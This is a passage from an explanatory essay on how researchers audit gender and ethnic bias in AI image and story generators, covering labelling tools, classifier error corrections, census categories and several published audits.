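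The researchers also built tools for viewing the images, on the grounds that many features of an image are hard to count. Luccioni launched the first tool in late October 2022, before the audit, according to PetaPixel's *New Tool Allows Users to See Bias in AI Image Generators* (2022). It let people compare prompts such as "ambitious CEO" and "supportive CEO". Gizmodo reported that the first prompt produced men in dark suits, while the second produced equal numbers of women and men. A later version, Hugging Face's *Diffusion Bias Explorer*, shows images from two models or of two occupations side by side.

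Another tool blends the faces for an occupation into an average, without assigning anyone a gender or ethnicity. The more the faces vary, the blurrier the average. The average face for hairdressers was blurrier than those for other occupations, and postal workers from all three models wore caps. A third group of tools finds pictures with similar colors or visual patterns. Using one of these, the researchers discovered that a model had treated "stocker", someone who fills shelves, as a breed of dog. A table of gender shares would not have revealed this error, even though the dog pictures were among those assigned to regions of human identity. Eight of the ten tools on Hugging Face's *Stable Bias* page later returned errors, so readers who want to explore the pictures this way may have to rebuild most of the tools from the published code.

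### Later versions of the idea

*MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, December 2025) compares generated pictures with text instead of reference pictures. A language model writes different versions of a prompt, such as a nurse of another gender or in another setting, and the method measures how well a set of generated pictures covers them. The score gets worse when some versions have no matching picture or some pictures match no version. The method uses this score to search for prompts that produce unusually narrow results. It can also find narrowness unrelated to identity, as with one model that drew most of its nurses in black and white.

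To check their score, Cohen and colleagues used it to rank 40 occupations by bias in the Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures from the Stable Bias audit. They compared this ranking with how uneven each occupation's gender balance was in the US workforce. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.72, against 0.68 for the Stable Bias ranking. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because with 40 occupations a difference of 0.04 would be too small to matter. With two other embedding systems, the new score reached only 0.63 and 0.62. The 40 occupations were the 20 most varied and the 20 least varied from the original audit, and leaving out the middle tends to raise a correlation. The Stable Bias ranking they used also matches the one for all three models pooled, whereas theirs used pictures from only one model.

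MineTheGap removes the direct circularity, because the tested model no longer produces the standard it is measured against. But the method still depends on a language model to generate the right alternatives and an embedding system to match them with images, and both were trained on human material that contains stereotypes. For the occupation check, the researchers supplied the alternatives themselves by combining a list of genders with a list of races, so that check also relied on predefined categories.

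Other studies have clustered images without using identity prompts. *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (2024) used software to propose criteria for grouping 1,800 pictures of nine occupations from two newer models, DALL·E 3 and SDXL. It produced ten criteria and found that SDXL's gender and race imbalances among nurses, firefighters and basketball players were larger than those in official statistics. *SCALEX* (2025) analyses representations inside the image generator. It tests whether "a doctor" lies closer to "male" or "female", then looks for broader clusters. This avoids an outside system like BLIP, but the researchers still chose the two labels.

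Despite this, researchers still label people directly, partly because it is simple. The September 2026 audit *Newer Is Not Fairer* ran 8,100 generated pictures through a face classifier that could output only "man" or "woman", and one author checked 50 of the results by hand.

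## Can software validly assign a gender to a generated face?

Software that labels generated faces usually comes from automatic gender recognition, a branch of computer vision whose developers try to identify people's gender from photographs or video. They proposed it for advertising, shop statistics and control of access to places such as bathrooms, and researchers who audit image models later adopted it. Some scholars think nobody should build or use it. Dong and Wang accept nearly everything these critics say about harm, but hold that an audit based on such labels can be sound. They distinguish a prediction's legitimacy, which is whether it deserves any authority over a person's gender, from the validity of measurements based on it.

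### The case against predicting gender

Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, examined 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017 in leading pattern recognition journals and conferences. Almost 95 percent of them treated gender as binary, 72 percent as unchanging, and 60 percent as a matter of visible anatomy. The last two figures are lower mainly because many papers did not discuss those points. One team wrote that they suspected a picture tagged "female" showed "a man in a wig", apparently without considering that the person might be trans.

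Much of Keyes's criticism concerns misgendering, or referring to people in gendered terms that do not match their gender. Psychologists have linked it to lower self-esteem and a stronger sense of stigma. Developers had suggested billboards that advertise cars to men and dresses to women. A trans man who sees one switch to dresses as he approaches can guess how the software classified him. In a bathroom, the same mistake could bring a guard or the police. Keyes also rejects the defense that every classifier makes some errors and trans people are few, because errors that fall mostly on one group amount to discrimination.

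In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) tested gender classification services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on 2,450 clear Instagram photographs of single faces, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags that people had put on their own posts. On average, the services' classifications matched the hashtag for 98.3 percent of the "woman" pictures and 97.6 percent of the "man" pictures, but for only 87.3 percent of "transwoman" and 70.5 percent of "transman". Accuracy was zero for "agender", "genderqueer" and "nonbinary" because the services could return only male or female. All four services classified as female a person who had written that nobody should use "she" or "her" for them.

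Error rates also varied with skin color. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that commercial gender classifiers had error rates of up to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and as low as 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Newer software may do better on both counts.

Keyes argues, however, that better training data would not answer the main objection. Any such system assigns a gender from outside, whether it relies on bone structure or clothes, while the lives of trans people are evidence that a person's own knowledge of their gender comes first. Keyes therefore calls a trans-inclusive system for defining someone's gender without their consent "a contradiction in terms".

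Dong and Wang add that people can, in Butler's account, shift gender norms by acting differently, whereas a classifier's boundary between "man" and "woman" stays fixed until a developer moves it. Some trans people have used such software to check whether they pass, and had to fit themselves to that boundary.

### From prediction to measurement

Dong and Wang define a prediction as illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and they concede that every gender prediction does so to some degree. They then borrow a distinction from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, for whom any restriction of a right infringes it, but only an unjustified restriction violates it. They conclude that a researcher may still use an illegitimate prediction if the purpose is good enough and no reasonable alternative would serve it.

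They then define imputation, a limited kind of prediction. A researcher imputes gender when she uses predicted labels only to audit or describe something that already exists, and draws conclusions only about the aggregate. Using software to estimate women's share of screen time across ten thousand film frames would be imputation, but using it to decide whether one visitor may enter a changing room would not. The boundary is loose because nothing in the software prevents the second use.

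In 2007, the trans writer Julia Serano distinguished two kinds of sexism. Traditional sexism ranks men and masculinity above women and femininity. Oppositional sexism targets people who depart from gender norms, and includes homophobia and transphobia. A trans woman can suffer both at once, which Serano calls trans-misogyny.

Much traditional sexism, such as an employer's refusal to hire women, depends on how the victims look to the person discriminating, and a label for perceived gender can capture that. A man who harasses women in the street, for example, may also harass a non-binary person he takes for a woman. Dong and Wang say that perceived gender is the right variable for studying recruiters who look at candidates' photographs online. It can be taken from those photographs, while self-reported identity may mislead. They consider self-reported identity the right variable for studying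 the wage gap, where perceived gender may mislead.

The method does not work for studying oppositional sexism. A classifier with two outputs labels every trans woman and non-binary person as either a woman or a man, so researchers cannot compare their treatment with anyone else's. The labelling also causes some of the harm that such a study would try to measure. Dong and Wang want other methods, and they criticize researchers who admit in a footnote that their labels exclude trans people but use the labels anyway.

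They also see a danger in calling every imputed label invalid. In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used estimates of borrowers' race to look for discrimination in car loans. Companies and political opponents who wanted to weaken the agency attacked the estimates as bad statistics. If researchers agreed that imputation never works, such attacks would succeed automatically, and some discrimination would go undetected.

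### When there is nobody to misgender

Among Dong and Wang's case studies, gender labels are easiest to justify for generated images. The figures have no identity, so a label cannot misgender them, and only their perceived gender can be measured. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) had defended their own labels on similar grounds in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. The remaining harm is that an audit that sorts faces into men and women reinforces gender norms by making those categories look natural.

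The argument about validity seems right, and it is hard to reject for generated images. Keyes had advised designers to look directly for whatever they were using gender as a proxy for, such as a shopper's interests. But perceived gender is not a proxy for anything in a count of generated engineers.

The case for calling these labels illegitimate is weaker. Dong and Wang call a prediction illegitimate when it restricts people's power to determine their own gender. A label on a person who does not exist restricts nobody directly, so the argument depends on the label's indirect effect on norms, and they offer no evidence of how large that effect is. An audit that publishes one percentage per occupation probably has little effect on norms. A company could have a much larger effect if it builds a gender classifier for routine testing and lets other teams reuse it on customers' photographs.

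Their distinction between the two sexisms is also less clear than it first appears. They call imputation unsuitable for measuring oppositional sexism, yet they note that people who look as if they break gender norms suffer for it whether or not they are trans, and that labels for such looks could measure some of this harm. The limit therefore applies to treatment that depends on identity or personal history. A labeller that recorded when most viewers would find a figure's gender hard to identify could show how often an image model draws such figures, but audits tend to discard that information.

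### How audits assign the labels

Many audits use CLIP to assign gender. The researcher gives it a picture and two captions, "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and takes the caption that CLIP scores as the better match. Commercial services such as Face++ and free classifiers such as FairFace first find a face and then classify it by gender.

Other audits use a visual question-answering model. Girrbach and colleagues cut each person out of the image and asked InternVL2 whether the person was female, male or unclear, shuffling the order of the options. Cutting out the person matters because other researchers had shown in 2023 that software can partly predict gender from background colors, even with the person removed. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* relied on a consensus of several models, since any single model has its own quirks.

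Some researchers label the images themselves. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of hospital jobs, researchers sorted 15,000 images by hand and voted on the few figures whose masks and caps made their gender unclear. They found the work easy because the six image models generated men and women with pronounced sex characteristics. In *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025), three researchers independently sorted pictures into male, female and unknown, and mostly agreed.

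The software often scores near-perfect accuracy in tests, but the score depends on what counts as a right answer. InternVL2 agreed with human annotators on 228 of 229 pictures, but these came from an existing test set, not from the five image models that Girrbach and colleagues were auditing. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used 1,832 generated faces and treated the word in the prompt as the truth, so every face in "a group of three Black women" counted as a woman's. By this standard, CLIP and FairFace were right about gender more than 99 percent of the time, and DeepFace 93 percent. The test is easy because an image model given the word "women" will tend to draw the obvious signs of one, and a labeller that has learned the same signs will find them. A neutral prompt doesn't push the figure towards either type, so those signs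 may be less obvious.

*Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, which compared seven automatic methods with labels from two people on 6,000 images that three image models generated from neutral prompts. Every method did worse on women than on men. CLIP correctly labeled about 97.5 percent of the men and 90.2 percent of the women, and Face++ about 98.1 and 77.1 percent. Wording also affected accuracy. A version of CLIP with captions such as "a photo of a person who looks like a woman", and an added option for uncertain gender, correctly labeled only 37 percent of the women.

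These figures are more relevant to an audit than the ones from Instagram, where the standard was each person's own hashtag. The 70.5 percent for trans men shows that the services were poor at recovering identity, but not how often ordinary viewers would have made the same mistakes. Viewers' judgement is the only standard available for a generated face, so it matters which viewers are asked. Dong and Wang suggest that studies of hiring should collect judgements from recruiters. Generated pictures can reach almost anyone, but the people who check the labels are often the researchers or their colleagues.

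*EquiSteer* (2026) also used two annotators from the laboratory, on 600 images, but it hid the software's answers from them and let them mark an image as uncertain. It examined whether disagreements between CLIP and people shift the reported gap between groups in one direction, which an accuracy figure alone cannot show.

### How a small error moves the share

Labelling errors usually push the result in one direction. Suppose viewers would see women in 10 percent of a model's pictures of engineers, and the labeller is right 95 percent of the time for each group. In 1,000 pictures, it correctly labels 95 of the 100 women, but it also labels 45 of the 900 men as women. The audit therefore reports 140 women, or 14 percent.

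In general, if p is the true share of women, a the accuracy for women and b the accuracy for men, the observed share is

q = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

The table below applies this formula to the imaginary labeller and to the error rates Lyu and colleagues found for CLIP and Face++. All figures are percentages of women.

| True share | Right 95% of the time for both groups | CLIP | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
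| 10 | 14 | 11 | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 46 | 39 |
| 90 | 86 | 81 | 70 |

If a labeller is equally accurate for men and women, its errors push the measured share of each towards 50 percent, which makes a skewed image model look fairer than it is. Unequal accuracy can make a balanced model look skewed. With the error rates of Face++, an image model that generated equal numbers of men and women would seem to generate far more men than women.

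Overall accuracy does not show this. About 73 percent of the figures that annotators could classify in the Lyu images were men, so a program that labeled every figure a man would have been right for the same share of them.

A researcher who knows the two accuracies can reverse the shift:

p = (q − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.14 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.10, the true share. The correction depends on accurate estimates of how often the labeller is right. If it were right 97 percent of the time for each group, an observed 14 percent would mean a true share of 11.7 percent, and if it were right 90 percent of the time, the true share would be 5 percent. The labeller's accuracy can also change when a developer releases a new image model that draws people differently, which makes it harder to tell whether the new model is less biased than the old one.

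Dong and Wang recommend adding up the labeller's probabilities instead of counting its final answers. If the labeller gives each of 100 pictures of engineers a 30 percent chance of showing a woman, counting final answers gives 0 women, while adding the probabilities gives 30. This works when viewers see a woman in about three out of ten such pictures.

They also prefer clothing, makeup and hairstyle to facial measurements as evidence, because people have more control over these cues and viewers do use them to judge gender. This is sensible advice for photographs of real people, but in an occupation audit it could introduce a new error, because a labeller that relies on clothing may mistake a woman in overalls and a hard hat for a man.

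### What auditors lose by dropping unclear pictures

Some generated pictures show an empty room, several people, or someone from behind. CLIP in its plain form still labels these pictures male or female. Auditors therefore try to filter them out, but the filter can distort the result more than the labelling errors do.

Lyu and colleagues tested a rule from an earlier study by Preethi Seshadri and colleagues. The rule drops any picture in which software finds no face or CLIP's confidence is below 90 percent. It removed 81 percent of the pictures that people could classify. On the remainder, CLIP was right 98 percent of the time, the highest accuracy of any method in the comparison. Yet the bias score for Dreamlike Photoreal, one of the three image models, came out 27 percent too high, and the least biased model ranked as the second most biased.

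Selection probably explains some of this, since the pictures CLIP classifies most confidently are likely to be the most stereotyped. Small samples may also explain some of it, because the filter left an average of about three of the 20 pictures per prompt. The score for each prompt is the absolute difference between the numbers of men and women, divided by the total. An image model that drew men and women with equal probability would score about 0.18 on average with 20 pictures and 0.5 with three, because three pictures can never split evenly.

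Girrbach and colleagues generated 3.2 million images and kept 2.3 million. They dropped 302,829 because nobody in them had a recognizable gender, and the others because they showed no people, showed men and women together, or came from prompts with too few usable images. In a sample of the images dropped for unclear gender, they found blurred or distant figures, faces in shadow, infants, isolated body parts and nonhuman creatures. Excluding most of these seems reasonable.

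Readers need to know how many figures the labeller found unclear. Suppose a labeller finds 60 men, 15 women and 25 unclear figures among 100 engineers. An audit that drops the unclear ones reports 15 women out of 75, or 20 percent. If viewers would see all 25 as men, the share is 15 percent, and if they would see all 25 as women, it is 40 percent. An image model that drew 16 men, 4 women and 80 androgynous engineers would also score 20 percent, although its pictures would look very different from the first set.

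### Non-binary and trans people in the counts

The annotators for Lyu and colleagues had a category for figures outside the guidelines, such as non-binary people. The published shares of men, women and low-quality images add up to 100 percent, so they seem not to have used this category. When the two annotators could not agree on a figure's gender after discussion, they classified the image as low quality, and so recorded a disagreement about how they perceived the figure as a defect in the image.

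*Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* reports a few figures with a mix of male and female features, and attributes them to errors in image generation rather than to an attempt at diversity. That may well be the cause, but viewers just see someone whose gender is hard to place. The reasoning is uncomfortably close to the "man in a wig" remark, which also explained away a combination of features that the categories did not allow.

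When Girrbach and colleagues repeated their labelling with "nonbinary" as an option, InternVL2 chose it for 332 of 5.7 million detected people, about one in 17,000. The team also looked for non-binary people among the unclear pictures and reported no evidence of any, though it is hard to say what such evidence would look like, since non-binary people have no common appearance. The result does suggest that InternVL2 almost never uses the label, and that the low count reflects the model as much as the pictures.

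Trans men and women are missing for a different reason. Most pictures of trans people don't show that they are trans, and Scheuerman and colleagues found that services could misclassify them even when there was a sign. Amazon's classified a shirtless trans man with surgical scars on his chest as female, and Microsoft's did the same with a bearded trans man holding up a syringe, presumably of testosterone. An engineer in a generated picture is neither trans nor cisgender unless the prompt or a caption makes them so, so neither better software nor a human labeller could count how many trans engineers a neutral prompt produces.

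Researchers can avoid guessing a generated figure's gender by naming the identity in the prompt. Eddie Ungless, Björn Ross and Anne Lauscher did this in 2023 and found that image models represented non-binary identities poorly. Such tests show how a model portrays the named group, and trans and non-binary people are well placed to judge those portrayals.

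## How findings on ethnicity depend on the categories and cues chosen

Most gender audits use the same two labels, so readers can compare their results, but audits of ethnicity have no standard list. Some use three groups and others seven, they draw the boundaries in different places, and they use different cues for ethnicity, such as faces, skin tone, names or ways of speaking. Any of these choices can change what an audit finds. For example, auditors must decide whether to count people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as White, as the US government did for decades before recently giving them their own category.

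### A group that changed category

Statistical Policy Directive 15 is the US government's standard for data on race and ethnicity. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal statistics, wrote it in 1977, largely to help enforce civil rights laws, and revised it in 1997. Until 2024, the White category included people with origins in Europe, the Middle East or North Africa (Texas Public Radio, 2024). A woman whose parents came from Lebanon therefore counted as White, even if she and her neighbors did not see her that way.

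The Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) combined the questions on race and ethnicity into one. People may now choose one or more of seven categories: White, Black or African American, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Middle Eastern or North African, which is new. "White" now refers to people with origins in Europe. The agency describes the categories as sociopolitical constructs, not as biological or genetic definitions of race. Quayshawn Spencer's claim that the official categories match five genetic populations has become harder to apply, since it concerned the five races in the 1997 standards.

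Adding a Middle Eastern or North African box changed some people's answers, but even an official definition does not settle who belongs to a category. In 2015 the Census Bureau tested forms with and without the box nationally. The share of Armenian respondents who chose White was 90.8 percent without the box and 79.0 percent with it, and 12.6 percent chose the new category. Many members of the public had asked the government to include Armenian, Sudanese and Somali people in that category, but only 8 percent of Sudanese respondents and no Somali respondents chose it. Most respondents in each of these two groups chose Black.

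The 2024 standard is still in force, but the government has slowed its introduction. The Office of Management and Budget (2025) moved the deadline for converting existing surveys from March to September 2029, and the Office of Management and Budget (2026) gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that the chief statistician had said the standard was under a new review. In May 2026 the Census Bureau dropped plans to revise its largest survey, the American Community Survey, in 2027, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). Some other agencies have already changed their forms, so an Egyptian American can be recorded as White in one federal dataset and as Middle Eastern or North African in another from the same year.

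In September 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) went further and proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census, arguing that the count should be "colorblind". Other surveys could still ask. Contreras (2026) reported in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* that the proposal had drawn more than 100,000 comments by the time the comment period closed on November 2. The bureau had not explained whether government records would replace people's own answers.

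A separate proposal would end the reports in which employers state the race and sex of their workers. The reports cover roughly 50 million people, according to Grossi (2026) in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*. Audits that compare pictures with the workforce depend on such data or on household surveys that statisticians check against the census.

### One set of pictures, two scores

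In an example with invented numbers, a model generates 1,000 pictures of engineers. Labellers see 620 people of European origin, 140 of Middle Eastern or North African origin, and 240 others. In the example's workforce, 70 percent of engineers are White by the old definition, including 3 percent whose origins are Middle Eastern or North African.

| Category | Pictures (%) | Workforce (%) | Difference (points) |
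|---|---|---|---|
| White, old definition | 76 | 70 | +6 |
| White, 2024 definition | 62 | 67 | −5 |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 14 | 3 | +11 |

The model draws too many White engineers under the old definition but too few under the new one. Under the new definition, the share of Middle Eastern engineers in its pictures is also nearly five times their share of the workforce. Sampling error does not explain the reversal, because with 1,000 pictures the 95 percent interval is only about plus or minus three percentage points.

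An auditor could also mix the two definitions by accident. Many face classifiers have a Middle Eastern category, but the labor statistics that Naik and Luccioni and colleagues used list only White, Black, Asian and Hispanic workers. An auditor who compared the classifier's 62 percent with the official 70 percent would report an eight-point shortfall, which is wrong by either definition, and would have no official figure to compare with the other 14 percent.

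Even when the categories have the same names, an audit's labels and its reference distribution may record different things, because the labels always come from observers and the reference distribution usually comes from self-classification. For people of mixed ancestry, the 1977 directive called for "the category which most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community", as the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) recounts. This is close to the observed race that labellers record. Since 1997 the government has preferred people's own answers. The 2024 text allows observation only as a fallback and encourages agencies that use it to keep to the seven broad categories.

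Census categories differ enough from those of face classifiers to affect comparisons between them. In the 2020 census, 43.5 percent of people who identified as Hispanic or Latino gave no race or were counted under "Some Other Race" alone, a category that face classifiers do not have. The share of Americans reporting two or more races rose from 2.9 percent in 2010 to 10.2 percent in 2020, though Contreras notes that the bureau attributes much of the rise to better questions and processing. Labellers normally have to choose one group per face, so the audit's shares cannot add up to more than 100 percent. Official shares do if they count people under every category they chose.

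### France, where the state does not count race

French official statistics have no racial categories. In 2007 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, ruled that studies of diversity may use facts such as name, birthplace or former nationality, but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. The national statistics office therefore records nationality and country of birth. In 2025 the census added an optional question about where people's parents were born.

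An auditor could use French figures to find out how many engineers have a parent from Algeria, but not how many are Arab or Black. The figures don't distinguish an engineer whose grandparents came from Algeria, or whose family has always lived in the French Caribbean, from most other engineers. A generated picture shows how someone looks but not where their parents were born. The auditor can therefore count perceived groups in the pictures and report their shares, or compare them with equal shares, but cannot show that the share of Black engineers is lower in a model's pictures than in France.

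Supporters of the French rule argue that official racial categories encourage people to think in racial terms, and critics reply that discrimination is harder to prove without those categories. Dong and Wang's dispute with the critics of gender prediction is similar, except that a French auditor imputing race would have little official data to check the results against.

### Six groups and 32 occupations

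In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, Nouar AlDahoul, Talal Rahwan and Yasir Zaki audited SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion. They trained a classifier on FairFace, a large collection of photographs that paid online workers had sorted by perceived race and gender. They merged two of FairFace's seven racial groups, East Asian and Southeast Asian, which left Asian, Black, Indian, Latinx, Middle Eastern and White.

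They then asked for close-up portraits of people in 32 occupations and generated 10,000 pictures of each. White was the most common label in 21 of the 25 occupations in their main comparison. Cleaners and security guards were mostly Black. Among the other seven occupations, most television presenters were White, most janitors were Black and most garbage collectors were Middle Eastern. They also tested eight other descriptions. Most pictures for "criminal" and "poor" showed Black people. For "terrorist", the most common label was Middle Eastern, and no pictures showed White people.

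With 10,000 pictures per occupation, most of the uncertainty comes from the classifier and the choice of groups. When the researchers asked SDXL for "a photo of a person", the classifier labelled 3 percent of the pictures Asian and 5 percent Indian, and they cited both figures as evidence that SDXL rarely generated these groups. US statistics, however, count people of Indian origin as Asian. Under that definition the share would be about 8 percent, somewhat more than the 6 percent of Americans who gave Asian as their only race in the 2020 census. Whether SDXL generates too few Asian people, judged by the US population, therefore depends on whether Indians are counted as Asian. The separate figures are still useful, because a viewer in Seoul may not feel represented by a picture of someone from Delhi.

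### Why group shares miss sameness

AlDahoul and colleagues noticed that SDXL's pictures of Middle Eastern men all seemed to show the same type, with brown skin and a beard. The women seemed to have nearly identical skin tones and wore traditional clothes. The researchers connected this uniformity to Orientalism, Edward Said's term for the Western habit of portraying Eastern peoples as simple and all alike.

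To measure the sameness, they generated 1,000 pictures for each race and used their race classifier to convert every face into an embedding. They compared faces by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If xᵢ is the embedding of picture i and n is the number of pictures in the group, the picture's score is

sᵢ = (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)

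which is its average similarity to all the others. White faces resembled one another least. Middle Eastern faces resembled one another most, with a mean of 0.61, and the mean for Latinx faces was 0.54.

Counting each group's share of the images cannot detect how much the people within a group vary. Suppose two models each draw 1,000 engineers, 100 of them Middle Eastern. One draws the same bearded man 100 times with small changes, and the other draws 100 people who differ from each other as much as its White engineers do. Both models score 10 percent, and a developer could raise the score by adding more copies of the same man.

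The researchers retrained SDXL on varied portrait photographs from Flickr, which reduced the mean similarity from 0.61 to 0.41 for Middle Eastern faces and from 0.54 to 0.39 for Latinx faces. The change was also visible in the new pictures used in their later survey experiments, which included men with varying amounts of facial hair and women with uncovered hair.

The scores are harder to interpret because the embeddings come from a race classifier. If the embeddings give extra weight to the features that separate one race from another, a high score may partly mean that the faces are typical of their label rather than that they look alike. The classifier also sorted the Flickr photographs by race for the retraining. It would have put some Middle Eastern people in another group because their faces did not fit the pattern it had learned, so the retrained model had fewer such faces to learn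 from under that label. Applying the measure to photographs of real people would show how much similarity to expect. Comparing the results with those from an embedding trained without racial labels would also help.

When a model draws members of a group alike, the group's measured share can also rise. This is because a classifier may recognize some members of a group more reliably than others, which is also why the Stable Bias audit could miss women in hard hats. If a classifier recognizes bearded Middle Eastern men more reliably than clean-shaven ones, retraining a model to draw both could make the group's share appear to fall even if its true share stayed the same.

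### Skin tone instead of race

Some auditors measure skin tone instead of using racial labels. In the 1970s, the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick created the oldest scale in common use, which sorts skin into types by how it reacts to sunlight. The *Gender Shades* audit used its six-type version. The sociologist Ellis Monk later designed a ten-tone scale with a better range of darker tones, and Google published it in 2022.

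Labeling skin tone requires fewer assumptions than labeling race, because it describes only the picture and not the person's ancestry or identity. It can also reveal colorism, the preference for lighter skin that exists within many ethnic groups. For example, if a model depicted Black lawyers with lighter skin than Black cleaners, a count by race would miss the difference.

But skin tone misses much of what people mean by ethnicity. AlDahoul and colleagues point out that it cannot distinguish an Asian person from a White person, or an Indian person from a Latinx person, when their skin tones match. A model that drew only light-skinned people, half of them East Asian, would show little variety in skin tone but a good deal in race, while one that drew only Black people of many complexions would show much variety in skin tone but none in race. Lighting also causes errors, because the same face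 can be rated several steps apart on the scale in a dim workshop and a bright office.

### Nine annotators

Human labellers see hair, features and clothes as well as skin, and they disagree with one another. *T2IBias* (Sufian, Distante and colleagues, 2025) used nine labellers to audit five freely available image models. Each model generated 100 pictures for each of ten occupations, making 5,000 in total. The labellers were Black, Latino-Hispanic, Middle Eastern, South Asian and White, and included men and women aged 25 to 55. Each labeller independently assigned every picture to one of seven groups. The study used the majority label and excluded pictures on which the labellers reached no consensus.

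This design is better than relying on two colleagues from the same laboratory. However, the list includes no East or Southeast Asian annotators, although the annotators had to distinguish between those two groups. Sufian and colleagues also do not report how often the annotators disagreed, or whether annotators recognized members of their own group more readily than other annotators did. Those results would have been the main benefit of recruiting annotators from several backgrounds.

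Majority voting hides disagreement even when it produces an answer. Suppose that for each of 100 faces, five annotators see a White person and four see a Middle Eastern one. The published result would be 100 White people and no Middle Eastern people. Adding up each group's share of the votes would instead give about 56 White people and 44 Middle Eastern people. Dong and Wang recommend a similar method for a classifier's probabilities.

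The two audits also used different ethnic categories from each other and from the government. The following table shows how each of the three would probably classify people of each ancestry.

| Ancestry | US standard, 1997 | US standard, 2024 | Classifier of AlDahoul's team | Annotators of Sufian's team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanese | White | Middle Eastern or North African | Middle Eastern | Middle Eastern |
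| Indian | Asian | Asian | Indian | South Asian |
| Filipino | Asian | Asian | Asian | Southeast Asian |
| Mexican | Any race, plus Hispanic or Latino | Hispanic or Latino | Latinx | Latino-Hispanic |
| Samoan | Pacific Islander | Pacific Islander | No category | No category |
| Navajo | American Indian | American Indian | No category | No category |

Neither audit could have identified an engineer as Navajo, because neither had a label for Navajo people. If a model had generated an image of a Navajo engineer, the software or the annotators would have had to choose another label or, in the second audit, fail to agree on one.

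When Sufian and colleagues tested SDXL, between 76 and 95 percent of the people it drew were White, depending on the occupation, and very few were Black. AlDahoul and colleagues had found that a third of its pictures of "a person" showed a Black person, as did most of its pictures of musicians and firefighters. The two teams used different occupations, prompts and labellers, and perhaps slightly different versions of the model, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the contrasting results. The contrast does suggest caution about any general statement on how diverse SDXL's pictures are.

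Qwen-Image, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave the most extreme result. In nine of the ten occupations, 95 to 99 percent of the people it depicted were East Asian, while 98 percent of its politicians were White. Its chief executives were among the nine, which contradicts Sufian and colleagues' conclusion that White men dominate high-status jobs in all five models. They also rank Qwen-Image as the most biased of the five, which is reasonable for a company that wants pictures for a worldwide audience.

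In China, pictures in which nearly everyone is East Asian may closely resemble the actual workforce. The Chinese state recognizes 56 ethnic groups, and about 91 percent of the population belongs to the largest, the Han. A Chinese audit might measure how often the model depicts Uyghurs or Tibetans, and the label "East Asian" would be of little use for that.

### Names as a cue in text

Generated stories have no faces, so researchers use other cues to ethnicity. They can put an explicit label in the prompt, such as "the Black woman works as a", and see how the model continues. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) object that most users never write such prompts. They instead gave five language models 100 open-ended prompts about school, work and relationships, collected 500,000 short stories, and used the characters' first names as evidence of race. The models date from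 2023 and are well out of date.

A name such as "Joy" can belong to anyone, so Shieh and colleagues did not assign each name to one race. They used Florida voter records, in which 27 million people state their own race, to estimate how likely a person with each name is to belong to each group. Sarah is 74.9 percent White in their data and Maria 72.3 percent Latina. The share of a race among n characters is then the average of these probabilities:

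p(race) = (1/n) Σᵢ P(race | nameᵢ)

The ratio compares a group's share of characters with its share of the population, so 1 means proportional representation. The typical ratio for White characters was between 1.25 and 1.34, depending on the setting. For Middle Eastern and North African characters in stories about work, it was 0.22.

The second figure shows how the gap in official statistics affects research. Florida's records have no category for Middle Eastern or North African voters, so Shieh and colleagues had to estimate the likelihoods for that group from names of people on Wikipedia, sorted by country.

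Averaging probabilities suits a large and varied group of real people, but language models repeat a few names very often. If a model called every character Sarah, the method would count 74.9 percent of its characters as White and the rest as members of other groups, although most readers would probably imagine a white woman every time. That share is 1.26 times the 59.3 percent of Americans whom the researchers count as White, so the model would look about as diverse as the ones they tested. The skew readers would perceive in the tested models may therefore have been worse than the ratios suggest.

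Names are more informative when the same name appears in different roles. Some prompts gave one character more power than the other, for example, a star student who mentors a struggling one. Across the five models, Maria was the struggling student 13,580 times and the star 364 times. John was the star 5,239 times and the struggling student 3,005 times. These counts do not depend on what share of real Marias are Latina. Some of the effect may come from the wording of prompts such as "an American star student who mentors a struggling student", where only the star is American, which may have encouraged the models to make the other student foreign. In one story, Maria has just moved from Mexico and needs John's help in Spanish class.

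Names are also a poor way to detect some groups. Shieh and colleagues found almost no characters whose names were more than 10 percent likely to be Native American, but very few common names in the Florida records could pass that threshold, because the group is small and shares many names with other Americans. The researchers also searched the stories for tribal names and for words such as "Native American" and found few, which is better evidence that the models left the group out.

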